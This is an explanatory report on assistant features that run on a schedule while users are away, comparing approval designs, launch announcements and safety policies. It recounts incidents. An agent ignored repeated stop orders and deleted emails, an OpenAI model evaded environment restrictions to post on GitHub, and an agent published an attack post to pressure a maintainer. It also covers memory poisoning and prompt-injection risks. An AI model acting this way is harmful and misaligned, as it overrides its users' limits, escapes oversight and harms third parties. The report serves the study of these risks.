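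Another remedy is to record where each memory came from. "Use version 4.2" deserves more trust if it came from the user's manager than from a forum, but an agent that shortens its notes may keep the recommendation and lose the source. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran tests based on a standard security benchmark and found that 96% to 100% of the memories that models wrote from outside text presented it as the user's own history or as an established routine. With one small model, only 8% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, yet 99% of the memories had lost their source, so an agent can have a low rate of immediate harm even when most of its memories can't be traced.

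Xu and colleagues have the surrounding software record the source of each memory, since the model's own summary is unreliable. Before a high-risk action such as a purchase, the software checks whether the user has confirmed it, and a memory derived from a web page can't authorise the action by itself. In their tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got through as long as the records were intact. Labels that the model could read but the software didn't enforce gave much less protection. In one set of tests, 97% of attacks still succeeded against one model and all of them against another.

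The records have to be complete and accurate. When 20% of the source information was missing, the system still stopped every attack, but only 81% of legitimate actions went ahead. When 10% of confirmations were forged, about 9% of attacks succeeded. The system also requires users to confirm more actions, and Xu and colleagues didn't measure how soon users would tire of doing so.

However, this system controls actions and lets outside material support an answer. It would stop an agent from installing the vulnerable software based on a forum post, but not from recommending it. For answers, a source label helps only if the user sees it, for example as a note that the advice came from a forum post the agent read on Tuesday night. Some memory systems could supply such a note. Among those compared in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), one links each fact to its source, while another keeps no source after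 condensing its log. Zhang and colleagues suggest source labels and separate sessions but tested neither, so it is unclear how much either would have lowered the rates they reported.

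## When a run can also act

An assistant scheduled to clear newsletters out of an inbox at 3 a.m. has to move messages while the owner is asleep. If it needs approval for each message, it stops at the first newsletter and waits for the owner to wake up. Standing permission lets it finish by morning, but nobody has checked that the messages it moved were newsletters.

Every developer that lets scheduled tasks change things has this problem. The table shows how five products handle it, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

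| Product | If an action needs approval and the user is away | What can go through without asking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The task pauses until the user reviews the action | Actions that OpenAI considers low-risk, unless another setting applies |
| Codex automations | The action fails | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Claude Cowork | The task waits, or finishes without the tool | Tools the user has set to "Always allow"; in automatic mode, also actions that pass a safety check |
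| Claude Code cloud tasks | A model usually decides, but some runs wait | Reading and writing in every included service, if the model allows it |
| Gemini Spark | The task may wait for confirmation | Bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks, and possibly other actions |

### Waiting, failing or carrying on

How often a ChatGPT task pauses depends on the permission level of the app it uses. By default, ChatGPT can take low-risk actions without asking, but riskier ones may need confirmation. OpenAI lists examples of actions that may need review, including sending an invitation, deleting a file, making a purchase and editing records, but it doesn't list the low-risk ones. Archiving an email is easy to undo, which suggests low risk, but it also edits a record in another service. A user has to try the newsletter task to find out whether it will run overnight without pausing.

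A pause for approval is easy to overlook. OpenAI advises users to check for a pending approval when a task stops responding. To avoid repeated prompts, users can choose "Always allow" for some connected accounts, but not for actions that need an additional safety review. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive action without showing a prompt.

According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled Codex runs skip approvals if the organisation's policy allows it, so they don't stall waiting for a user. Each run works inside a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach, and any attempt to act outside it fails. On the middle setting, Codex can change files in the project folder but can't use the network or other apps. The sandbox enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. However, Codex can change anything in the folder without asking, and a user who turns on full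 access removes most of the protection. OpenAI recommends trying the instructions by hand before scheduling them, then reviewing the first few results.

In Claude Cowork, a user can set a tool to "Always ask". Anthropic warns that a scheduled task may then wait for an answer or finish without the tool, but doesn't explain when each happens. If the task finishes without the tool, the rest of the work gets done, but the result may look complete when it isn't. For example, a weekly report might leave out one team's figures because Claude couldn't open the spreadsheet.

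Google designed Gemini Spark to ask before certain actions, including sending messages, changing the user's data, buying things and submitting web forms. One of Google's main examples of a Spark task is archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from mailing lists, but it's unclear whether archiving counts as changing data. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, a guide to another Gemini feature, has the same ambiguity. It suggests a daily task that archives unimportant emails at 7 a.m., which hardly anyone would schedule if they had to confirm every message.

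Google states that, as an exception, Spark can make bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks, the company's to-do list app, without confirmation. Spark can delete items as well as add them, so a misunderstood request could empty someone's list overnight.

### Letting a model decide

Anthropic relies more on a second check by a model. When a Cowork task's approval mode is "Automatically approve", Claude screens each action for safety before it runs. According to Anthropic, this screening skips tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connected service marks them as destructive. A user who always allows email so that a task won't stall may therefore also turn off the screening for it. Sending an email destroys nothing, so the service might reasonably leave that tool unmarked. Cowork does require explicit permission before it permanently deletes files.

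Claude Code's cloud tasks have changed the most. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic told users that Claude could use every tool from an included service, including tools that can write, without asking during a run. A new task still includes write access to all of the user's connected services by default, but most runs now start in auto mode. A run still waits for a person if its actions are repeatedly blocked, or if an action matches a rule that always requires asking.

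Anthropic also treats the stored instruction as an assignment, not as consent. If a task's instructions tell Claude to email a customer, that alone doesn't count as approval to send the email during a run. This partly addresses a weakness Anthropic found in auto mode, where the checking model sometimes treated a vague request as permission. It also means that some actions must wait for a live answer even though the user asked for them when setting up the task.

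Anthropic has loosened its rules on where cloud tasks can publish code. Programmers keep separate versions of a project, called branches, so that they can review changes before merging them into the main version. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted cloud tasks to branches whose names began with "claude/" unless users switched on a setting that allowed changes to other branches. Claude still uses a "claude/" branch by default, but the task's instructions can now direct it to a different one. To enforce a restriction, users have to set rules on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Those rules may not stop a task if the user's own account can bypass them, because a task on Anthropic's servers has the same access as the user.

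Colleagues may also not realise that an assistant is acting, because anything a cloud task does through a connected account, including sending Slack messages, appears under the user's name. The user may wrongly think the work was done, because the run history marks a run as successful if it ended without a technical failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work. The user has to open the transcript to find out about missing tools or blocked network requests.

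For some tasks, the simplest solution is to block an action. Anthropic lets organisations stop Claude from sending email while still allowing it to search and summarise messages, and individual members can't override this. A blocked action never needs approval, so it can't leave a run waiting. According to Anthropic, administrators can also decide whether members may give standing permission for tools that write.

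Claude's browser extension also has prohibitions that apply in every approval mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails among them. The guide doesn't explain how far software enforces these prohibitions and how far they depend on Claude following the rules.

### An hourly newsletter task

Suppose someone has a backlog of about 20,000 messages that look like newsletters. An hourly task selects and archives 200 of them per run, but 40 of each 200 aren't newsletters, such as bulletins from a child's school. The owner looks at the results after ten runs in one day. The table uses these invented numbers to compare four ways of setting up the task.

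| Design | Messages wrongly archived | Newsletters correctly archived | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | 400 | 1,600 | Find 400 messages among 2,000 |
| Approval for each message | 0 | 0 | Start answering prompts |
| Drafts only | 0 | 0 | Check a list of 2,000 proposals |
| Reversible, at most 100 a day | 20 | 80 | Check 100 messages and restore 20 |

With standing permission, the task does most of the work and gets most of it right. The number of errors that build up depends on when the owner checks. If no one checked before the task finished the backlog, which would take 100 runs, or just over four days, it would have misfiled 4,000 messages.

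If each message needs approval, the task stops at the first one. In a product that starts a new session for each run, the owner might return to ten questions about that same message, because it is still waiting for approval. Answering 2,000 prompts at five seconds each would take about two and three-quarter hours, and some of the 400 mistakes would probably still get through because people tend to accept familiar prompts.

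In the drafts-only design, the assistant could add a label such as "Archive?" to each message and leave it in the inbox. Later runs would skip the labelled messages, so after ten runs the owner would have 2,000 proposals to check in one place. Reading 2,000 subject lines at two seconds each takes about 67 minutes. Reviewing them grouped by sender would be much faster, because the owner could reject all the school bulletins at once. An owner who accepts the whole list without reading it would get the same 400 mistakes as under standing permission.

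Even if the owner doesn't check for a week, the daily cap of 100 messages limits the damage to 140 misfiled messages. But at that rate the backlog would take 200 days to clear, so the cap is most useful during a trial period. The owner checks the first 100 messages, changes the instruction to leave school bulletins alone, and then raises the cap.

A quick check is better for detecting frequent mistakes than for confirming that a task works well. If a task misfiles one message in five, an owner who opens ten at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the task misfiles one in a hundred after its instruction is corrected, the same check has only about a 10% chance of finding one, and the owner would need to open about 300 messages for a 95% chance.

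### What drafts, undo and caps can do

Drafts and approvals both require a person's decision before the final step, but an approval interrupts the run, while a draft lets it finish and leaves the decision for later. In one of Google's examples for Gemini Agent, the assistant fills in a coffee order so that the user only has to confirm it. Drafts work best when nothing else depends on the user's decision. An assistant planning a trip can draft ten emails overnight, but it can't sensibly book a non-refundable hotel until the user has accepted the flight.

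Undoing a mistake also takes longer than making one. To reverse something Spark has done in Gmail or another Google service, the user follows a link in its confirmation message and makes the change there. Fixing one calendar entry this way is easy, but restoring 400 emails is tedious unless the assistant has labelled everything it moved. Deleted emails may be recoverable only for a while, because mail services often empty the trash after a set period.

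Some consequences remain even after the user restores everything. If at nine the task archives a message saying that a plumber will arrive at noon, and the user restores it that evening, the user has still missed the plumber. Archiving is safest for messages that can wait longer than the user usually takes to check what was archived. For outgoing email, a developer could hold each message until eight in the morning to give the user a chance to cancel it.

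A cap should limit whatever does the harm. ChatGPT's limit of 720 event-triggered runs a day wouldn't protect an inbox, because one run could archive a thousand messages. The spending limit Google lets users set for purchases suits its purpose better because it restricts how much they can lose. A mail task would need a similar limit on messages, and the software should count them, because a model that is only given the limit in its instructions may miscount or lose track of it.

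### An inbox deletion that its owner watched

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted in Willison (2026), ended "don't action until I tell you to." The agent lost track of that condition and started deleting emails.

Yue was away from the computer running the agent, but she was following it on her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she asked it to explain itself and then told it three times to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

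Accounts of the loss differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports a loss of more than 200 emails, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says "hundreds". The headline in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover them.

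Yue says her instruction was lost because her real inbox was much larger than the small one on which she had tested the agent. The size triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room in the context window. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) reports that she called relying on the earlier test a "rookie mistake". Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says that she had removed all such instructions she could find, but might have missed some.

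Yue's absence from her desk doesn't explain why the deletion began, and watching by phone wasn't enough to stop it. Both her original limit and her orders to stop were messages to the model. A mail connection that could read but not delete would still have been unable to delete after compaction, and a stop button handled by the software wouldn't have needed the model to obey. Yue would probably have lost more if she had been asleep, because a comment in the agent's commands described repeating the process until everything old was gone.

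### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model OpenAI built to work on its own for very long periods. The company had given a limited number of people monitored internal access to it.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack. The benchmark's rules required participants to submit results on GitHub. The model got around the restrictions on its environment and submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

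OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone was watching that run, or how it discovered the submission. It says it found the model's problems in general through limited, monitored use. The conflicting instructions were one cause, and the model's persistence was another, since earlier models had given up at the same point. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which resembles what happened to Yue. A person at the screen might have noticed the model's attempts, but would have had to watch for an hour.

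The post also identifies a weakness in approving actions one at a time. Each step may look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result the user would have refused. OpenAI therefore paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire run. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to evade a limit, it can stop the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The run may therefore have to wait for an absent user, but only when the monitor flags something.

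OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that those they missed were low in severity, but gives no figures. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. The command had no effect because it timed out, so the low severity rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI restored limited access and says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since.

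### An agent whose owner rarely looked

The owner of an agent called MJ Rathbun was much less involved. In February 2026, the agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Willison (2026) reports that Shambaugh learned of the post from a link in the agent's reply to his rejection.

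At first, Shambaugh didn't know who owned the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder, he had told the agent to set up timed jobs that looked for code projects, made changes and submitted them. He gave it "very little guidance" from day to day, and most of his messages were short questions, such as whether there were any blog updates.

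The operator had set some limits. He ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it away from his files but didn't protect the people it wrote about. He also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This made it harder for any of them to notice a problem while he wasn't looking.

Of the three incidents, this one is the strongest evidence that the user's absence matters, because a person who read the post before publication could have stopped it. It is uncertain whether this operator would have, because the description of his role comes from him, and he has an obvious reason to play down how much he steered the agent. The harm also depended on the agent being able to publish under its own account without approval. If it could only have saved drafts, the accusation would have stayed private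 until the operator chose to publish it.

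## What the launches said about safety

Most users learn what an assistant may do in their absence from the announcement that introduces the feature, or from a help page if they open one. Between January 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta launched or relaunched such features at least eight times. Six questions help to compare what they told users at launch:

1. Did the company mention that the feature runs with nobody watching?
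2. Did it name a risk that follows from this?
3. Did it specify which actions need approval?
4. Did it report a safety test?
5. Did it explain how to stop the feature?
6. Did it point to a system card that covers the feature?

The first table covers only blog posts and release notes from the time of each launch. Companies often rewrite help pages, so a warning in a later copy may have been added after the launch.

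| Launch | Nobody watching | Risk from this | Approvals | Safety test | How to stop | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Tasks, 14 January 2025 | No official announcement | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini scheduled actions, 6 June 2025 | Implied | No | No | No | Partly: a settings page | No |
| ChatGPT Pulse, 25 September 2025 | Yes | No | No | No, only student feedback | Partly: connected apps can be turned off | No |
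| Scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, 25 February 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini Spark, May 2026 | Yes | No | Yes, with two examples | No | Partly: users choose whether to turn it on | No |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks update, 17 June 2026 | In passing | No | No | No | Yes: pause or delete | No |
| Meta AI recurring tasks, 24 July 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT event-triggered tasks, 25 August 2026 | Implied | No | Partly: no list of actions | No | No | No |

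"No" means only that the launch text contains nothing on the point. The company may have covered it elsewhere.

The first row is nearly empty because OpenAI had made no official announcement by the evening of the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT’s autonomous capabilities expand with scheduled tasks and reminders* (2025). OpenAI must have published some instructions, since the article relays the company's explanation of how to manage tasks. Each of the other seven launches has a text to examine.

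### Absence as a selling point

None of the seven texts mentions a risk of running without a user present. Most present the user's absence as a benefit. In its announcement of recurring tasks, Meta (2026) told users that they need to set up tasks only once, and "then you can leave Meta AI to handle them". Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) presents Spark's ability to keep working after the user closes the laptop as one of the product's main attractions.

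The word "unattended" appears once, in OpenAI's release note of 17 June 2026: "unattended tasks may automatically pause after a period of inactivity". The sentence is about routine task management and doesn't mention that a task might do something unwanted before it pauses.

Some of the texts are too short to include much detail on any subject. Citron's post on Gemini's scheduled actions has fewer than 200 words. The entry for Cowork in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) has two sentences, one partly about a new menu and the other directing readers to a help page. Anthropic had used similar wording three months earlier, when it added scheduled tasks to its Chrome extension: "Set it once and Claude handles it from there." The same update let users approve a plan and have Claude carry out the whole workflow without asking again.

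Two of the texts mention approvals. Google wrote that Spark was designed to ask before high-stakes actions "like spending money or sending emails". In an example earlier in the same post, Spark checks the inbox for news from the children's school and sends a daily digest to the user and their partner. If the digest goes by email, either the user has to confirm it every day or Spark doesn't always ask before sending an email, and Google didn't explain which.

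OpenAI's note on event-triggered tasks has one sentence on safety, which says that actions requiring approval pause until the user reviews them. It doesn't list those actions. It also doesn't mention that a stranger may be able to start a task by sending an email, although its first example is a task that responds to an email.

Meta's announcement doesn't mention approvals. Axios (2026) reported at the launch that Meta AI could access Gmail and Google Calendar, and Meta wrote that the assistant was "starting to take action on your behalf". The announcement's examples are mostly things to read, such as a daily briefing, a running plan sent every Monday and an alert about new trainers. A user who connected a mailbox that day couldn't tell from the announcement whether Meta AI might also send or delete mail, or whether it would ask first.

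The texts discuss stopping future runs rather than one already under way. OpenAI's June note explains where to pause or delete a task, which prevents the next run, but not what happens to a run that has already started. Meta came closest to addressing a run in progress, telling users they could redirect the assistant while it prepared a report or a plan, for example by asking it to cut a section. That helps a user who is present, but the announcement contains no instructions for pausing or deleting a recurring task.

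None of the seven launch announcements reports a safety test. OpenAI described its June update as faster and more reliable but gave no figures. Google planned to give Spark to "trusted testers" for a week before its wider release, and OpenAI had asked students what they thought of Pulse. Neither company reported what its testers found about safety, and OpenAI reported only what made Pulse useful.

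### Pulse's sentence on safety

OpenAI's announcement of Pulse has only one sentence on safety, in which the company says that topics pass through checks "to avoid showing harmful content that violates our policies". The sentence comes directly after a paragraph on connecting Gmail and Google Calendar.

The sentence does address a real risk. Pulse chose its own subjects, so it could have shown an extreme diet to someone who had only asked about running. Checking the topics is a sensible safeguard, and was probably the most obvious one for a product that only showed cards.

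OpenAI didn't explain whether the check covered the topic before the research began or the finished card afterward, or what happened to a card that failed. Checking only the topic could miss a harmful card. "Lowering your cholesterol" would pass as a topic, but the card might still advise somebody to stop taking their medicine.

The check also seems unsuited to harm that arrives by email. If a fraudster writes that a parcel is being held for a small customs fee, Pulse could turn the message into a card reminding the user to pay. The check might not stop the card, because parcels aren't a harmful subject. The card might also look more trustworthy than the email, because it comes from the user's own assistant and appears beside genuine items such as a dinner reservation. There is no public record of Pulse doing this, and Gmail's spam filter would catch many such messages first. OpenAI may also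 have had safeguards it didn't describe. But the announcement invited people to connect their mailboxes without mentioning messages written to deceive the assistant or its user.

In a separate section on limitations, OpenAI said that Pulse might show "suggestions that miss the mark", and that users could correct this by telling ChatGPT. The section mentions no other specific kind of error, such as false statements or missing information, and adds only that Pulse "won't always get things right".

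By June 2026, when OpenAI was about to retire Pulse, the feature's help page had more detail. OpenAI described the safety checks as "layered", said they covered its policies for models as well as for usage, and told users how to report a card that might break its terms. It still didn't describe the layers or report how often they failed. A company has some reason to keep a filter's workings private, since people could use the details to get around it, but an error rate would reveal much less.

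A single sentence about safety might have been enough for a product that only showed people things to read. But OpenAI used the same announcement to look forward to connecting more apps, taking "richer actions" and making progress while users weren't asking for anything. It discussed the benefits of these plans at some length and left out the risks. Pulse closed before it could take any of those actions, so its users never needed an explanation of the risks. People who later used ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks did need one, and the note that introduced those tasks is even shorter.

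### Warnings in the later help pages

The companies' help pages say much more about safety than their announcements do. The second table covers the same questions for four help pages and gives the month of each copy. The pages may have been different at launch.

| Help page | Nobody watching | Risk from this | Approvals | Safety test | How to stop | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse, June 2026 | Yes: background reading of mail and calendar | No | No | No | Yes: turn Pulse off | No |
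| Gemini Spark, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a list | None in its safety sections | Yes, including a run under way | None in its safety sections |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks, October 2026 | Not directly | Only that a task may stop responding | Partly: sending messages or changing outside data "may" need it | No | Yes: pause or delete | No |
| Claude Cowork safety guide, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, including a run under way | No |

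Only Google and Anthropic name a risk that comes from the user's absence. Anthropic's guidance can be dated more precisely than Google's because earlier versions survive.

Anthropic introduced Cowork in January 2026. Its announcement, *Cowork* (2026), warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, might misunderstand an instruction, and could encounter prompt injections on the internet. It described the security of an agent's real-world actions as "still an active area of development in the industry". The announcement contains more about risk than any other discussed here, and it came six weeks before Cowork could run on a schedule.

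In an archived copy of its safety guide from 10 February, Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions and to stop a task immediately if something felt wrong. This was reasonable advice for a product that people used while sitting at their computers. The copy does not cover scheduled tasks, which arrived fifteen days later.

TechRadar's *Good new for forgetful workers* explained that a scheduled Cowork task at first ran only if the computer was awake and the Claude app was open, and that a missed task would run once the computer woke up. The user was therefore still likely to be near the computer. On 7 July, Anthropic began moving these tasks to its own servers, where they could run with all the user's devices switched off.

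Advice on scheduled tasks appeared sometime between those dates. AgentContext's *Using Cowork Safely*, a third-party summary of the guide that survives in a copy from June, already includes it. So Anthropic warned users about scheduled tasks before it removed the need for an awake computer, though the surviving copies don't show whether the warning was there on 25 February. AgentContext calls the awake computer "a constraint, not a safety property", which seems right because a laptop can be awake in an empty room.

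By November, the guide had a full section on the subject. In Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the company acknowledges that users can't monitor scheduled tasks in real time, and gives four pieces of advice:

- Begin with low-risk tasks, such as summaries.
- Avoid sensitive files and actions that are hard to undo, including sending messages and making purchases.
- Review the results after each run.
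- Pause or delete tasks that are no longer needed.

A user can follow all four pieces of advice without being present during the run, for example by choosing a safe task on Monday afternoon and reading the result on Tuesday morning. This makes the advice more useful than a general instruction to be careful. Its main weakness is the third item, which is easy to follow for a weekly report but almost impossible for an hourly task.

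The second item is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the product. On the day Anthropic began letting scheduled tasks run without a device, it also announced that Claude could send email through Microsoft 365 if a company's administrators enabled this. Anthropic didn't advise users in the announcement against combining the two. The help page on scheduling suggests a daily summary of the user's email, and it's unclear whether a mailbox counts as sensitive. Anthropic also suggests having Claude regularly "sort, clean up, or process files", and mistakes in the cleanup may be hard to undo.

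Both the February and November versions of Anthropic's guide state that users remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and changes to data. The November version adds "Actions taken by scheduled tasks running on your behalf" to the list. This is fair if the user wrote a careless instruction, but less fair if a stranger's email hijacked the run, because Anthropic accepts in the same guide that the user couldn't have been watching and that its defences may fail.

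OpenAI's help page for scheduled tasks is mostly about how to operate them. OpenAI tells users to review the account, event, conditions and instructions "before relying on the task", but doesn't explain why a task might be unreliable. The page has a clear warning against putting passwords or health details into a task's instructions, because anyone with a shared link can read the instructions, but it has no comparable warning about what the task might do by itself.

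### Supervising a scheduled run

Google gives the plainest warning, on its help page for Spark. It advises people to avoid scheduling tasks they find sensitive, because if a schedule runs while they are offline, "you may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". Google also calls active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk while using Spark" and says its safeguards aren't intended to replace supervision.

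Together, these two passages mean that the user of a scheduled task can't provide the most important protection while offline.

Google's advice makes sense if people schedule only tasks where a mistake would do little harm and stay at the screen for everything else. Google probably intends this, since the warning comes under the heading "Avoid scheduling tasks that you find sensitive". Its example of a delayed flight fits this approach, because Spark notifies the traveller and proposes a change to their itinerary, which they can ignore if it is wrong.

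Google's list of situations requiring extra attention covers almost everything Spark is for. It includes important tasks, websites where the user has signed in, anything where a mistake could be a problem, and any use of connected apps such as Google Workspace, which includes Gmail. Yet the first suggested task on the same page is to declutter the user's inbox. In the May announcement, Google's first example of a recurring task was to check the user's credit card statements every month for hidden subscription fees, and most people would consider those statements sensitive. Someone who followed the advice strictly would have to reject both tasks or be online when they ran.

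Users can be online to watch some scheduled tasks. Someone who has Spark prepare a news update at eight could open the task at eight and watch, but this would take up time the schedule was meant to save, and most people would give up within a week. Users can't plan to be online for a task that waits for an event, such as a flight delay, because they don't know when it will happen. Spark can also run 15 tasks at once, which is too many for a person to watch.

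Supervision, as Google uses the term, includes more than watching, so an absent user can still do some of it. Before the run, they can leave an app unconnected or write a narrower instruction. If Spark has waited for confirmation, they can read the request carefully when they return. Afterwards, they can see which files Spark read or changed and delete the data it left in its remote browser. However, they can't notice a run going wrong and press Stop.

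During that interval, the user depends entirely on Google's own safeguards. Besides asking for confirmation, Spark is designed to refuse prohibited requests and stay on websites relevant to the task. These safeguards may work well, but Google doesn't report how often they fail. It tells users that they "don't guarantee protection against all risks" and describes them as insufficient without a person.

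The page also gives examples of what a prompt injection could make Spark do, including posting private information from the user's email on a public website, forwarding mail to an outside service without the user's knowledge, and installing compromised software that keeps extracting data. These examples appear in a general passage on agents, and Google doesn't connect them to scheduled tasks, which may run when nobody is there to see a strange website open.

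AgentContext reaches a similar conclusion about Cowork. It recommends watching for signs that Claude is drifting from its task, such as opening files the user never mentioned, but notes that this requires the user to be actively present and "doesn't transfer to scheduled tasks". Some of the advice in Anthropic's own guide also depends on the user being present, such as telling users to "stay close to tasks with real-world consequences". The guide's section on schedules advises people not to schedule such tasks. Google's page would be clearer if it did the same and described what to do for a run that nobody can supervise.

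Turning Spark off pauses a user's schedules, and turning it back on automatically resumes them. Someone who turns Spark off after a bad run, then turns it on a month later for another job, will presumably also restart the schedule that caused the trouble. Google mentions the automatic resumption in a tip at the end of the instructions. It is safer to delete or correct the faulty schedule before turning Spark back on.

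### Why the announcements say so little

The companies have a reasonable defence for the earliest launches. ChatGPT Tasks could send reminders and look things up, but it couldn't buy anything, and SiliconANGLE called it "pretty limited". Siri and Alexa had been setting reminders for years, and few people would expect a safety statement about a birthday reminder. Citron's examples included a daily summary and five ideas for a blog, and Pulse produced cards that its users could ignore. Warnings on every harmless feature would also make people less likely to read the warnings about risky ones.

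The models that power these features had system cards, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already published tests of the main component. The developers may have thought that adding a scheduler left little new to test. However well a model's card substitutes for one on the feature, the companies could at least have told readers which card to consult. It wasn't obvious which card applied to Spark. Google announced that Spark runs on Gemini 3.5, but Willison (2026) found the answer in Google's FAQ about which model it uses confusing.

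Announcements are also advertising, and companies usually put warnings on help pages. Google put its advice on sensitive tasks near the top of Spark's help page, under "Before you use Gemini Spark", and the Cowork release note refers readers to a page of instructions. The companies also limited access, so a serious failure would have affected fewer people. Pulse was a preview for Pro subscribers, and Spark went to a small group of testers and then to Google's highest-paying customers in the United States.

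This defence becomes weaker as the features do more. By August 2026, ChatGPT could respond to a stranger's email while the user was away and take some actions without asking. OpenAI introduced this in a short release note with one sentence on approvals. The help page was published with it, but users who rely on the announcement have no reason to think they should read further. The note could have included a one-line link to what can go wrong when the user is away.

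The companies' restrictions suggest that they take these risks more seriously than their announcements imply. On OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans, an administrator has to allow event-triggered tasks before members can create them. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, these tasks are off by default, and OpenAI tells customers not to use them for protected health information. They aren't available in workspaces that follow FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Plus and Pro subscribers can set them up without anyone else's permission. The reasons for the restrictions may be mostly legal, since hospitals and government agencies have to meet rules that don't apply to a person's own mailbox. Even so, an individual would learn more about which features need caution from the restrictions than from the launch note.

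In November 2026, Anthropic began letting some users in the United States link their bank accounts to Claude, but Claude's scheduled tasks can't use those accounts. OpenAI lets scheduled tasks use linked financial data, though it excludes financial and health data as sources for event-triggered tasks. Neither company explains its decision on its help page for scheduled tasks, so users have to guess whether Anthropic's stricter rule is for safety, privacy or some technical reason.

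Anthropic's help page *Get started with Claude Cowork* says more about testing than the other help pages do. It says the company tested auto mode internally and hired outside specialists to attack it before making it the default in Claude Code, and that it used the results to strengthen the mode in its other products. The page gives no figures, though Anthropic published some elsewhere, and the testing covered programming rather than tasks like preparing a weekly report or handling a mailbox.

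Meta gave a much fuller account of its safeguards when it launched its personal agent, Muse, in September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a separate component called Sentinel, which allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user. People can give Muse read-only access to a service, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a certain period. Meta's executives acknowledged that asking for approval too often leads people to agree without thinking, so Muse requests approval for sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

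Muse can do more than the recurring tasks Meta launched in July, so it needed a longer explanation. But Meta AI could already read users' Gmail in July, only about six weeks before Muse launched. Anyone who set up a daily briefing then had the same reason to want to know whether they could let the assistant read their mail without letting it change anything.

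## Whether such a feature calls for its own safety report

When a company adds a scheduler to an assistant, it usually leaves the underlying model unchanged, and it has normally already published a system card for that model. Whether it must publish anything more depends on which changes require a report under its own safety policy or the law, and on how serious a harm must be to count.

### The companies' own policies

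OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the most severe risks from its models. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when OpenAI launched Pulse, event-triggered tasks and dots. ChatGPT Tasks launched earlier, under a trial version that covered catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models (OpenAI, 2023).

Version 2 contains a clause that could cover a scheduler. OpenAI applies the framework to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" and gives "significant new features" as an example. Letting a model work all night while its user sleeps seems to qualify. But the change must also make OpenAI's existing reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable", and there must be a plausible chance of the model reaching a dangerous level of capability that those safeguards don't address.

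The levels concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a faulty scheduled task cost each of ten million users $1,000, the total would be $10 billion, far below the economic threshold.

The case for a safety report is stronger for an always-on agent than for a morning briefing. OpenAI lists several arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, can't cause severe harm. One is that the model has no means "to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". A dot wakes repeatedly, keeps memory and has its own computer, so it has means to persist. If OpenAI had relied on this argument for a model, using that model in dots would weaken the argument, and the company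 would have to reassess its safeguards.

Even then, OpenAI might not publish anything. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI promises to release results for "major deployments", but doesn't define the term in that section.

OpenAI is now replacing its Preparedness Framework because, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, a week before event-triggered tasks did. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December.

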